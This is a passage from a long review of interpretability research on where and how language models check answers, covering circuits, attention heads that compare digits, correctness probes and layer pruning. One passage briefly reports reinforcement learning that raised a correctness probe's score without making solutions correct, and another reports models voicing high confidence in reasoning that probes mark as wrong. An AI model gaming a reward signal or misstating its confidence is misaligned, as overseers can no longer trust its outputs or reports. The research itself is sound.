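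In these experiments the answer is already in the text, so they don't directly test whether late layers check an answer the model has not yet written. But they are among the few studies of checking that trace which parts of a model cause its verdict.

### Errors in one place or in two

In each prompt, Bertolazzi and colleagues ask whether a piece of reasoning contains mistakes and give a short word problem with a worked solution. The prompt stops just before the verdict, so the next word should be "valid" or "invalid" (or a similar pair). In one problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more, and the correct solution is "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples." The error is either in the equation ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples") or in the final answer ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). The researchers wrote eight templates with different wording and, for each type of error, generated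 6,000 pairs of prompts from each template. Each pair has one prompt with the error and one without, and a model gets credit only if it judges both correctly.

Either error makes the solution contradict itself, so a model can detect it by comparing 16 with 13, without adding 5 and 8. That shortcut fails if the error appears in both places, as in "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples." To reject this solution, a model has to use the fact that 5 + 8 is 13.

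| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% |
| Phi-3-mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% |

Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right, since the model has to be right twice. Three of the models score below that on repeated errors. Qwen2.5 1.5B scores so low because it calls most of the wrong solutions valid. All four models gave the correct sum every time when they had to complete the equation themselves, so weak arithmetic doesn't explain the low scores. The Qwen model trained for maths shows the largest gap, detecting nearly every contradiction but almost no repeated errors.

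### Finding the connections that matter

Bertolazzi and colleagues studied how the models detect errors by looking for a circuit, a small set of connections that is enough to reproduce the model's verdict. Each connection, or edge, carries one component's output into the input of a later component. An experimenter can change what passes along one edge and leave the rest alone, as in path patching.

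Testing every edge by activation patching would take far too long. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 84,715 edges at each token position, and each would need its own run. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. The researchers run the model on both prompts of a pair and record what each component writes. Then they run one backward pass, the calculation that training also uses, to find out how strongly the verdict would respond to a small change in each component's input. The score of the edge from component i to component j is

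score = |(z(i, error) − z(i, no error)) · ∂P/∂x(j)|

Here z(i) is the output of component i, x(j) is the input to component j, and P is the difference between the logits of "invalid" and "valid". The derivative is computed on the prompt without an error. Suppose a head's output differs between the two prompts by (0.5, −1.0), and the derivative is (2.0, 0.3). The score is then |1.0 − 0.3| = 0.7, so patching this edge should shift the logit difference by about 0.7.

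The next step is to decide how many edges to keep. The researchers started with the 100 highest-scoring edges and added 20 at a time until the circuit's faithfulness was between 99% and 101%:

faithfulness = average of (logit difference of the circuit / logit difference of the full model) × 100%

If the full model separates the two verdicts by 5.0 and the circuit alone separates them by 4.95, faithfulness for that pair is 99%. The researchers scored the edges on 5,000 pairs per template and measured faithfulness on the other 1,000.

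This gave one circuit for each template, and the researchers kept only the edges that recurred across templates. For errors in the equation, 245 edges appeared in at least five of Qwen2.5 1.5B's eight circuits, and together they had a faithfulness of about 100%. For errors in the final answer, the 53 edges common to all eight circuits were enough. The two sets share 49 edges, which alone have a faithfulness of 79% for errors in the equation and 83% for errors in the answer. The model therefore seems to use largely the same mechanism to detect both kinds of error.

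Most of these edges are in the middle layers, at the token where the final answer appears. A smaller group is in the late layers at the last token of the prompt, where mainly MLPs write to the final output. The late layers therefore help produce the verdict, but the comparison behind it happens earlier. Phi-3-mini has more late edges than the other models, including some from attention heads.

The method has two weaknesses that affect these findings. Its scores assume that components respond linearly, which is a poor approximation for attention heads that switch sharply from one token to another. A circuit with 100% faithfulness can also be incomplete, because the omitted edges may include some that make "invalid" more likely and others that make it less likely by the same amount.

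The choice of prompts matters even more. The researchers built the circuits from pairs that the model had judged correctly, and each error in those pairs was a contradiction between two written numbers. A model that sometimes recomputed the sum might not need to on these prompts, so the circuit could omit that ability. This is a particular concern for Phi-3-mini, which caught 41% of the repeated errors by some means.

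### Heads that compare digits

Within the circuits, Bertolazzi and colleagues found what they call consistency heads, attention heads that respond to matching numbers. One is head 2 in layer 12 of Qwen2.5 1.5B. This model reads numbers one digit at a time, so 16 is two tokens. At each digit of Jane's final total, the head attends strongly to the corresponding digit in the equation if the two match.

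For "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the head links the two 1s but not the 6 and the 3. If both numbers are 13 or both are 16, it links both pairs of digits. Its attention pattern is therefore the same for a correct solution and one that repeats an error. Every number in the dataset lies between 10 and 19, so only the second digits can differ. The researchers also found heads that attend strongly to numbers that differ.

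To test whether these heads control the verdict, they ran Qwen2.5 1.5B on solutions with a repeated error and replaced the attention patterns of six consistency heads in layers 12 and 13. The new patterns came from solutions with an error only in the equation:

A(repeated error) = α · A(error in the equation only)

With α = 3.1, the model detected many more of the repeated errors. The other three models also improved substantially when the researchers patched two to six heads with α from 3.1 to 3.4. As a control, the researchers patched the same number of randomly chosen heads.

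The patch makes the model behave as if two matching numbers were different, and its verdict of "invalid" happens to be right. This is good evidence that the verdict depends on comparing the digits. But the patched heads still don't check the sum, and the same patch would presumably make the model reject correct solutions too. The patch also scales a head's attention weights so that they add up to more than 3, when they normally add up to 1. The experiment therefore shows what these heads can do when amplified, not how much they contribute in an ordinary run.

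The patched heads are in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.2 3B's 28 layers and layers 10 to 16 of Phi-3-mini's 32. The two heads in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B are both in layer 13 and occupy the same positions as two of the six in the ordinary Qwen model. None of the heads is much past the halfway point, and Llama's begin far earlier than the others.

### The sum arrives too late

The models can add 5 and 8 but don't use the result. To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the circuit that computes the sum. They cut the text off after "5 + 8 =" and compared it with versions containing other numbers, such as "3 + 9 =". In all four models, most of the edges that determined the sum were in higher layers.

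They also trained linear probes to read the correct sum from the residual stream while the models processed solutions with a repeated error. The correct number never appears in these solutions, so the probes can't simply copy it. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the probes succeeded only in the higher layers. Sums also appeared late in Llama 3 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B, even though those models were larger and most of their sums were harder.

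This is too late for the consistency heads, which are in layers 12 and 13, because an attention head can read only what earlier layers have computed. Qwen2.5 1.5B has layers 0 to 27. If the correct sum is complete at the written result only after layer 22, then only heads in layers 23 to 27 can read it from later tokens.

The model could add 5 and 8 again at each later token, but if it always needs about 22 layers to do so, the sum will still be missing from the middle layers.

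But the rule doesn't explain why there is no second check in higher layers. In principle, five layers are enough for a head to compare the finished sum with the written one. The circuits in the Qwen models contain little sign of such a comparison, so training apparently didn't produce one that matters on these prompts.

If models miss repeated errors because they compute the sum too late, models that compute it earlier should detect more of them. Phi-3-mini fits this prediction well, because its probes were already fairly accurate in the middle layers and it detected the most repeated errors. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B may not fit. The paper's appendix describes Phi-3-mini as the only model with significant accuracy in the middle layers, but a figure caption there reports moderate accuracy for Qwen2.5-Math too, and that model detected the fewest repeated errors. Computing the sum in time may be necessary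 for the check but not sufficient, since the heads also have to use it.

### Moving the sum to an earlier layer

The most direct test of the timing explanation is to give the early layers the sum. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the vector from layer 22 at the first digit of the written result and added it to the vector in layer 1 at the second digit:

h′(1, second digit) = h(1, second digit) + h(22, first digit)

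The shift by one token makes sense because the model predicts the next token at every position. At the 1 of "16", it predicts the second digit, so by layer 22 the vector there should encode the correct digit, 3. When that vector is added at the next token, the incorrect 6, the early layers there receive both the 6 and information about the 3, and the consistency heads in layers 12 and 13 can read the combined vector.

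The paper reports an accuracy improvement of "around 81%" on repeated errors. This almost certainly means percentage points, which would raise accuracy from 12.4% to about 93%. A relative improvement of 81% would raise it only to 22%, which the researchers would hardly have described as "effectively closing the validation gap". Accuracy on solutions with an error only in the equation did not fall much, so the added vector doesn't seem to have destroyed what the model already used to detect those errors.

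This remedy uses one fixed pair of layers for the whole model, unlike the similar remedy that Biran and colleagues tried on two-step questions. The gain is therefore less likely to come from a lucky choice of layers for each item.

The repair doesn't show what the added vector does. It might let the model compare the correct digit with the written one, or it might push the verdict towards "invalid" without any comparison. The paper doesn't specify whether the researchers added the vector to both prompts in each pair. If they did, the second explanation would fail, because a general push would make the model reject the correct solutions and lose credit for those pairs. Another useful control would be to add a vector from a different sum. If the model compares digits, a vector that encodes 7 should make it reject a correct 13.

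The intervention also worked well in Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B (layer 22 to layer 1) and Phi-3-mini (layer 24 to layer 1). Llama 3.2 3B improved only modestly when the researchers added a layer 16 vector to layer 2. They attribute the modest gain to the simplicity of their approach. Llama also doesn't split numbers into single digits, which may have contributed because the intervention relies on the step from one digit to the next.

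### Evidence from larger models and other tasks

All the sums add two single-digit numbers, and the largest model has 3.8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026. In an earlier version of the abstract, Bertolazzi and colleagues used the separation of checking and computing to explain why "current LLMs" struggle to detect simple errors. They limited the explanation to smaller models in the published version. Nobody appears to have repeated the circuit analysis on a large model or a reasoning model, but several studies have used other methods to look for signs of error detection.

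*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to the generate-then-check claim because it reads the models' activations at the equals sign, before they write an answer. In Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, probes could recover both the digit the model was about to write and the correct digit. Other probes predicted whether the answer would be right. For three-digit problems in Phi-3, the digit probes were over 90% accurate in the final layers. The late layers therefore contain much of the information a check would need, but when the model writes a wrong sum, it has not used that information to correct itself.

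For longer calculations, the clearest signs of an error may again be in the middle layers. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) measured how well drops in the cosine similarity of a 32-layer model's activations predicted wrong final answers on competition maths. It used AUC, the probability that the measure ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. AUC peaked at 0.718 in layer 14, and layers 8 to 18 did substantially better than those near the top or bottom. However, the peak is moderate and was found by comparing 32 layers on 200 generated solutions, so it doesn't locate a checking mechanism very precisely.

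The same study found that the best layer for detecting errors was not the best for correcting them. The model solved 29.2% of the problems when the researchers used layer 14 to trigger and apply corrections, and 44.0% when they used layer 16. But they had calibrated the correction vectors at layer 16, which gave that layer an advantage.

Larger models also carry information about their errors that they don't report. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) covers models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. A linear probe distinguished correct from incorrect written reasoning with an AUC of 0.95, but the models' average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 for incorrect reasoning and 4.87 for correct reasoning. The probe also worked on DeepSeek-R1, with an AUC of 0.852. The researchers could not use the signal to repair the errors and conclude that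 it reflects the quality of the computation without controlling it.

The best evidence for a check that affects the verdict comes from factual questions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether it was correct. They focused on the line-break token immediately after the answer, where the model can attend to the question and the answer but not yet to the instruction to check it.

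A probe on layer 30 of 62 at the line break predicted the model's later verdict with an AUC of 0.986. The best prediction from the model's stated confidence, its answer probabilities and the answer's actual correctness reached 0.908. Patching the activations there also restored error detection after the researchers had corrupted the information about the answer. The model therefore appears to evaluate an answer as soon as it has read it, and the evaluation can be decoded near the middle layer. The main findings also held in Qwen 2.5 7B.

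This check seems to rely on more than whether two copies of an answer match, since the text contains only one copy of a trivia answer. Timing may partly explain the difference from arithmetic. Models can often recall a fact by about the middle layers, early enough for a check there to use it, while a sum is usually still incomplete at that point. Even so, Gemma accepted 68% of its own wrong answers, compared with 98% of its right ones.

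## How a reasoning model checks an answer it has written

Reasoning models write out attempts at a problem before they give a final answer, and they judge many of these attempts along the way. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to do this in a fixed format, which let them trace how attention heads match two numbers and how later layers turn the match into a verdict. The three heads they found most important are all in layer 17 of 36.

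### The CountDown task

In CountDown, the model must combine three or four numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target, using each number only once. In one example, the numbers are 20, 14 and 40 and the target is 28. The model writes four failed attempts, such as 40 + 14 + 20 = 74, and adds "(not 28)" after each. It then works out that 40 × 14 / 20 is 28 and adds "(this works)".

Lee and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B, a base model with 576 attention heads, and trained it by reinforcement learning with the recipe used for DeepSeek-R1. The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for putting its reasoning between the required markers, but none for checking its attempts.

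Reinforcement learning often makes a model's outputs less varied. This is usually a drawback, but it made the model's checking easier to study, because the trained model ended every attempt with either "(this works)" or "(not" followed by the target. The verdict came right after the opening bracket, so the researchers could compare the model's activations at that point across hundreds of attempts. In ordinary reasoning, they would first have had to find where the model judged its answer.

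To check its answer, the model only has to compare the written result with the target. Both are in the text, so it doesn't need to redo the arithmetic. One of the paper's examples shows how this check can fail. The numbers are 3, 87 and 38, the target is 46, and the model's first attempt is 87 − 38 − 3, which is correct. But the model wrote the result as 113 and rejected it. It correctly judged that 113 is not 46, but didn't notice its arithmetic error. The small models that Bertolazzi and colleagues studied had a similar weakness.

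### From matching numbers to a verdict

Lee and colleagues first applied the logit lens at the position just before the model's verdict. The top words from the last few layers included "success", "yes" and "bingo" when the result was right, and "not" and Chinese words for "does not conform" and "incompatible" when it was wrong. The model writes only "this" or "not" there, so the late layers seem to represent success or failure more generally than the next word requires.

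The researchers then trained a linear probe at every layer to tell right results from wrong ones. Its accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. They appear to have read the activations one token earlier, where the next token is an opening bracket whether the result is right or wrong, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting the next word. The accuracy would be less impressive if most attempts were failures, because a probe that always output "wrong" would also score well.

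The researchers used the probe mainly to find the parts of the MLPs that write the verdict. In every layer, they selected the 50 neurons whose output vectors (the directions they write in) were most similar to the probe's direction for success, and the 50 most similar to its direction for failure. One success neuron in layer 30 promotes "correctly" and "accurately", and a failure neuron in layer 26 promotes Chinese words for "failed" and "not enough". Most neurons with such clear meanings are in the second half of the model, from layers 18 to 36.

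Only attention can bring in the target from the prompt, so Lee and colleagues looked for attention heads that placed at least 10% of their attention on the target when the model had just produced the right result. They found 33, all but one in the first 22 layers. These heads attend to earlier occurrences of the current token. When the model has written 28, for example, they attend to the 28 in the prompt. They resemble the digit-comparing heads that Bertolazzi and colleagues found in models judging written sums.

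### Switching off the heads

To test whether the verdict depends on these heads, Lee and colleagues took 300 problems on which the model had found and accepted a correct solution. They had the model solve the problems again, but switched off the heads whenever it was about to give a verdict. With all 33 heads off, the model nearly always rejected the correct solution and kept searching. For comparison, they also switched off randomly chosen heads.

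They then looked for a smaller set by ranking the heads according to how strongly each one's weights would activate the success neurons:

score = average over i of φ(g(i)W_OV) · (u(i)W_OV)

Here W_OV is the matrix that converts what a head reads into what it writes, g(i) and u(i) are the gate and input weights of success neuron i, and φ is the gate function. The formula ignores normalisation and all the layers between the head and the neuron, so it can only suggest which heads to test. The researchers switched off heads one at a time in this order and found that three, all in layer 17, were enough to stop the check. With these three off, the activations of most of the top success neurons fell to near zero or below, which is good evidence that the heads activate the neurons.

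The three-head set is the smallest from several rankings, and most of the other rankings gave sets of 8 to 17 heads. One head in layer 17 appears in every set. Lee and colleagues therefore describe the three heads as a critical component, not the complete circuit.

The test also included only correct solutions. Most attempts in the published examples fail, so the model may output "not" by default when it has no evidence of a match. If so, the heads supply the evidence for accepting a result, and the experiment doesn't show whether rejecting one also depends on them.

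### Switching off the MLP neurons

Switching off the success neurons had a weaker effect. The probability of "this" after a correct solution fell from 0.98, but "this" remained the most likely token. The paper gives inconsistent values for the reduced probability: 0.70 in the main text, 0.54 in the caption of the figure the text describes, and 0.51 (with 0.49 for "not") in the caption of a longer version of that figure.

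All three values appear to be the average probability of "this" at the last layer over 300 correct solutions with the success neurons switched off. They can't all be right, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The lower values might come from an earlier run, or from an experiment in which the researchers also switched off the failure neurons.

The difference affects how much the late MLPs seem to matter. At 0.70, the verdict is less certain but still fairly reliable. An average of 0.51 could easily include many problems on which "not" was the more probable word, and a model that samples its words according to their probabilities would reject nearly half of its right solutions. The neurons therefore contribute a good deal to the verdict, but the heads' output must also reach the prediction by other routes.

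The model rejected correct solutions more often when the researchers also switched off the failure neurons, which is surprising because those neurons should be inactive after a correct solution. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the leak through closed gates that Dam and Gopalakrishnan also studied. The leak reverses an inactive neuron's output, so an inactive failure neuron adds a little evidence of success. For example, one failure neuron in layer 27 promotes "inefficient" and a Chinese word for "failed", and its reversed vector promotes "successful".

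### The base model and a larger reasoning model

The model could already check its answers before reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B, without that training, could also solve CountDown problems when given five worked examples in the same format. Switching off its target-reading heads again almost always stopped it from accepting correct solutions, if we count cases where it accepted a solution only after first rejecting it. Switching off the three heads in layer 17 had a smaller effect than in the trained model. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

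A Stanford student project, *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), found similar evidence after training Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same task. A probe at the end of the model's reasoning predicted whether the solution was right with an AUC of 0.912 after supervised training and 0.982 after 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model, the check is harder to stop. Lee and colleagues lowered the attention threshold to 5% because the prompts were longer, and 552 of the model's 1,920 heads passed it. Switching off 351 of these worked better than switching off all 552. Even then, the model usually marked a right solution as wrong and then corrected itself, writing something like "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works." With the original threshold of 10%, the intervention fully succeeded in 0.4% of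 cases and partly in 25%.

So no small group of heads is known to control the check in the larger model, and removing 18% of its heads probably disrupts many other functions too. However, its late neurons look similar to the small model's. The researchers converted the small model's probe direction into the larger model's vector space, using a linear map fitted to the two models' token vectors. The neurons most similar to the converted direction promote words such as "success", "solved" and "cannot".

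### Where correctness is readable in other models

Most prompts don't contain the right answer, so a model has to judge an answer from what it learned in training. Lee and colleagues speculate that similar directions in the residual stream represent these judgements, but they did not test this. Other researchers have measured where correctness can be decoded on ordinary questions, but have not traced how the model computes it.

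Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, used a method that needs only 50 example questions. They ran a model on each question followed by a right or a wrong answer, took the vector at the last token and scaled it to length 1. They then averaged the difference over the questions:

direction = average of [h(right answer) − average h(wrong answers)]

The method scores each new answer by taking the dot product of its vector with this direction, then picks the highest-scoring option. In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the best layer was between 56% and 70% of the way through the model. The table shows accuracy on ARC, the set of school science questions, for four of the models.

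| Depth setting | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 53.0% | 65.0% | 62.8% | 55.6% |
| 0.70 | 60.6% | 67.6% | 82.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 65.6% | 74.8% | 50.9% |
| 0.90 | 49.0% | 62.4% | 68.8% | 50.4% |

The peak is clear in the Qwen models, but accuracy in Gemma and Llama varies little with depth. The real peaks in two Llama models may also be earlier than reported, because Armstrong and colleagues tested no depth setting below 0.60. Llama 3.1 8B did almost as well at 0.60 as at its best setting of 0.65, and the layer selected for Llama 3.2 1B was the shallowest one tested. The best depth for Qwen2.5 7B is somewhat uncertain. The paper lists the model with 32 layers, but it has 28, so if the researchers used layer 22 as they report, its best depth was 79%.

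At layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, the highest-scoring option was right 53.2% of the time and the lowest-scoring option 54.0% of the time. These figures add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if many options had tied scores, so the results for that layer are probably an artifact.

A direction learned on one kind of question often failed on another. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the ARC direction was only 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than a baseline that picks the most probable answer text. A direction learned on TruthfulQA itself was 38 to 52 points more accurate than the baseline. On HellaSwag, the ARC direction did 11 to 27 points worse than the baseline. If a fixed group of layers checked every kind of answer, one might expect a more general signal.

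*HSRM* (Li and Zhu, 2026) found a somewhat different pattern in longer answers. Li and Zhu sampled several solutions to each maths problem from Qwen3 models and trained a small transformer to pick a correct one using the activations at the end of each reasoning step. On GSM8K, the transformer could identify correct solutions from many layers, but it generally did best with the upper ones. The last layer did well but was not always the best.

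Combining the last four layers of Qwen3 1.7B gave an AUC of 0.724, compared with 0.714 for the last layer alone, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. A network of similar size that read only the words of the solutions reached 0.519, barely better than guessing. Correctness was therefore much easier to predict from the activations than from the text, at least for a network this small.

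These results don't necessarily conflict with the earlier peaks, because Armstrong and colleagues scored short answers with a single direction, while Li and Zhu used a network that could combine many weak clues from a whole solution. The position in the text can matter more than the layer. In Qwen3 4B's reasoning mode, the AUC was 0.672 when the verifier read the entire reasoning and 0.884 when it read only the answer written afterwards. Li and Zhu suggest that activations during the reasoning often reflect a wrong idea that the model later drops.

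*The Geometry of Reasoning* (2026) uses changes in activations from layer to layer to predict whether a model's reasoning is correct, so even the best single layer may not contain all the available information about correctness.

### Knowing that a problem has no solution

A model can also judge the question instead of the answer. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, used 313 solvable maths problems and 1,102 versions made unsolvable by a missing fact or a contradiction. They trained one probe to predict whether the problem was solvable, which they call knowledge, and another to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable in its written response, which they call verbalization.

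In most models, both probes worked best in the middle-to-late layers and then levelled off or became slightly worse. The researchers chose layer 16 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and layer 36 of 48 for Qwen3 30B. The verbalization probe was more accurate in every model. In Llama, its AUC was 0.844, compared with 0.655 for the knowledge probe.

One problem asked how many licence plates have two different letters, then required the two letters to be the same. Llama's knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable, but its verbalization probe predicted that the model would treat it as solvable, and the model answered 1170. Across all the models, the verbalization probe's reading differed more than the knowledge probe's between responses that invented an answer and those that declined to answer.

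### The depth at which a written verdict settles

Probes show when information about correctness becomes available, but a model asked to verify an answer also has to produce a verdict. In *RKSC*, Sekar (2026) tried to save computing time by stopping this verification run before the last layer. At each layer, the system applies the logit lens and calculates the entropy of the prediction. It stops once the entropy is low and nearly constant. In Qwen2.5 7B, it stopped at layer 18.4 of 28 on average.

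The average entropy was 9.82 nats at layer 1, 3.08 at layer 12, 1.08 at layer 19 and 1.04 at layer 28. By layer 19, the prediction was about as concentrated as it would get, equivalent to an even choice among roughly three tokens. Sekar concludes that the later layers don't affect the verdict.

Entropy alone can't establish that. A prediction of 90% "yes" and 10% "no" has the same entropy as 10% "yes" and 90% "no", so the late layers could reverse the verdict without changing the entropy. Comparing the leading token at layer 19 with the one at layer 28 would be a better test. The conclusion does have some indirect support, because the whole system changed only six outcomes in 1,616 checks, and Sekar attributes all six to a separate shortcut that skips verification.

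The reported stopping layer is also hard to reconcile with the stated settings. The system should stop when the entropy is below 8.0 nats and has changed by less than 3.0 since the previous layer. Layer 4 already meets both conditions, with an entropy of 7.41 and a change of 0.81. The reported average entropy levels off at around layer 19, but this is weak evidence that the verdict settles there. The study by Kumaran and colleagues is more informative because their probe predicted the verdict itself, at layer 30 of 62.

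### Readable information that the model doesn't use

Suppose a layer's vector is (2, 1) after a right answer and (2, −1) after a wrong one. A probe that reads the second number separates the two perfectly, but if every later layer reads only the first number, the model behaves the same way in both cases.

A model's activations can contain information about whether an answer is correct even if the model never evaluated that answer. For example, models make more mistakes when they add longer numbers, so a probe that detects the length of the numbers will predict errors fairly well.

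In the CountDown experiments, probes could usually distinguish right results from wrong ones after the first few layers. But switching off three heads in layer 17 made the model reject its right solutions, even though it left the activations in all the earlier layers unchanged at that token. Without those heads, the later layers couldn't use what the early probes had detected to reach the right verdict.

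Xiros and colleagues tested directly whether models use the directions that their probes had found. They added a probe's direction w to the residual stream h as the model wrote its response:

h′ = h + mαw

Here w has length 1, α is the average length of the vectors at that layer, and m controls the strength of the push. In Qwen3 4B, strong pushes along the verbalization direction made the model call 60–80% of the solvable problems unsolvable, compared with about 1% normally. Applying the push only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated an unsolvable problem largely removed this side effect, and the model still declined to answer a larger share of the unsolvable problems than without the push.

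In Gemma 4 31B and Llama 3.1 8B, the same kind of intervention changed the probes' readings but did not measurably change how often the models declined to answer. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that a probe can detect a signal that does not influence the output. But the researchers intervened at only one layer and along one direction for each probe, so the two models may use information about solvability in some other form.

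Changing a model's output by adding a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction either. Lee and colleagues added their probe's success direction to layers 24 to 36 of the CountDown model, with a large multiplier. When the target was 46 and the model had reached 52, it wrote "Yes, we got it!" A vector that strong may just make words of success more likely, whatever the model would otherwise have computed. In another of their three examples, the model wrote "Indeed" after a wrong result but then looked for another combination.

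Switching off the heads is better evidence that the model normally uses the signal, because it removes something the model was already doing. But a signal the model uses may not be a reliable measure of correctness. When Yeung and Ramaswamy added their highly accurate probe to the reward for reinforcement learning, the model's performance collapsed. A likely reason is that training raised the probe's score without making the solutions correct.

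### A verdict is also an answer

After writing "28 (", the CountDown model has to predict "this" or "not", just as it would have to predict "Rome" or "Paris" after "The Colosseum is in". Its attention heads collect the relevant numbers, mostly in the first 22 layers, and later MLPs help promote the right word. One could track the answer margin of "this" over "not" through the layers. The late layers are generating an answer at this token, in the form of a judgement.

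A late neuron that promotes "correct" doesn't necessarily check answers, because it may be active in any text where "correct" is a likely next word, such as a grammar lesson. Lee and colleagues studied these neurons only on CountDown, so it isn't clear whether the neurons respond to correctness in general or only help to write words about it.

A verdict can also be wrong, and later layers in the same forward pass don't reliably catch the mistake. With the three heads turned off, the CountDown model still had 19 layers in which it could have compared the two numbers another way, but it almost always wrote "not". The 14-billion-parameter model recovered from most of its wrong verdicts, but only after it had written them. To produce the word "Wait", it ran all its layers again, with the rejected solution and the verdict now in its input.

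## Deleting, reordering and repeating layers

Engineers remove layers to make models smaller and faster, and their experiments also bear on the generate-then-check claim. If late layers check answers, removing them should leave most answers unchanged but let more errors through. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers mainly to see how other layers reacted. Most of the studies below instead measure the effect on accuracy, and several alter many layers at once.

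### Robust middle layers

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of consecutive layers from seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. To choose a block of n layers, they measured the angle between the residual stream entering it and the stream leaving it:

d = (1/π) arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) )

A cosine similarity of 0.95, for example, corresponds to an angle of 18 degrees and a distance d of 0.10. They removed the block with the smallest distance, which was usually deep in the stack but did not include the last layer. They then briefly retrained the shortened model on ordinary web text.

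Accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then fell suddenly to chance. The fall came after removing 45–55% of the layers in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and about 20% in Qwen models. If the removed layers had been catching many errors, accuracy should have dropped much sooner. However, the removed layers could still have done some checking that the remaining layers took over after retraining.

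On GSM8K and HellaSwag, however, Llama 2 70B's accuracy dropped as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers. They suspected that long written answers might be the cause, so they had the model reason in writing on MMLU, but accuracy still stayed flat. They concluded that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for stored knowledge. But the intact model scored only about 43% on MMLU with written reasoning, compared with 69% without it, so its accuracy had less room to fall.

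In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) changed the order of layers without retraining, mainly in Llama 2 7B. They kept the first and last layers in place and altered those in between. Performance declined gradually when they ran the middle layers in reverse or random order, but it declined less than when they skipped the same layers. A middle layer can therefore still contribute when its input comes from a different layer than usual.

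They also ran the middle layers in parallel, giving each the same input and passing the average of their outputs to the last layers. No middle layer could then check another's output, yet performance still declined only gradually on every test except the maths test GSM8K. Layer order may matter for maths because maths requires checking, but it may equally matter because one step of a calculation uses the result of another. The last layers always ran after the middle ones, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the layers thought to check an answer run before it exists.

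Replacing the middle layers with copies of the centre layer did the most harm. Performance quickly fell to chance, which means that the middle layers do different things even though they tolerate reordering.

### Four overlapping stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The altered models generally kept their original top prediction in 72–95% of cases, but changes to the first layer were catastrophic. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one.

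Lad and colleagues combined these results with earlier findings to propose four stages. In the first, the model joins tokens into words and names. In the second, it builds features such as a word's meaning in context, while the logit lens still shows no confident prediction. In the third, which starts at about the middle of the stack, groups of neurons promote plausible next tokens. In the last, other neurons suppress leftover features and the prediction narrows.

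None of these stages is verification, although the last one comes closest. Lad and colleagues identified the suppression neurons from their output weights, which show which tokens a neuron can suppress but not whether those tokens are wrong. They also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block in the second half of the model narrowed the final prediction, and repeating one at 80–90% of the depth also improved benchmark scores. The extra pass must have improved some answers, but it could have added evidence for the right answer without checking the current one.

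They caution that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer can take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may not follow the average pattern.

### One exam scored in two ways

A layer's apparent importance depends on how researchers score the answers. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and tested both models on MMLU. In likelihood scoring, researchers count the option with the highest probability as the model's answer without having it write anything, while in generation scoring the model has to write a response that leads to a final answer.

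Under likelihood scoring, only removing the earliest layers did much harm. Under generation scoring, accuracy also fell substantially when Song and colleagues removed middle or deep layers. Most layers were therefore dispensable one at a time under likelihood scoring, but the model could not necessarily do without all of them together.

Likelihood scoring and generation scoring can disagree. Suppose B is the right option and, after a layer is removed, the logits are 4 for B, 3 for A and 5 for a line break. Likelihood scoring compares only the options, so B still wins. In generation scoring, the model writes a line break and may never return to the answer. Small errors also add up over a long text. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining a solution, only about 13% of 200-token solutions would avoid such an error.

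*On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports that removing a single layer could sharply reduce accuracy on maths and programming, while news summaries remained largely stable. Having to generate text therefore doesn't by itself make a task sensitive to layer removal. The most sensitive layers differed between model families and between tasks.

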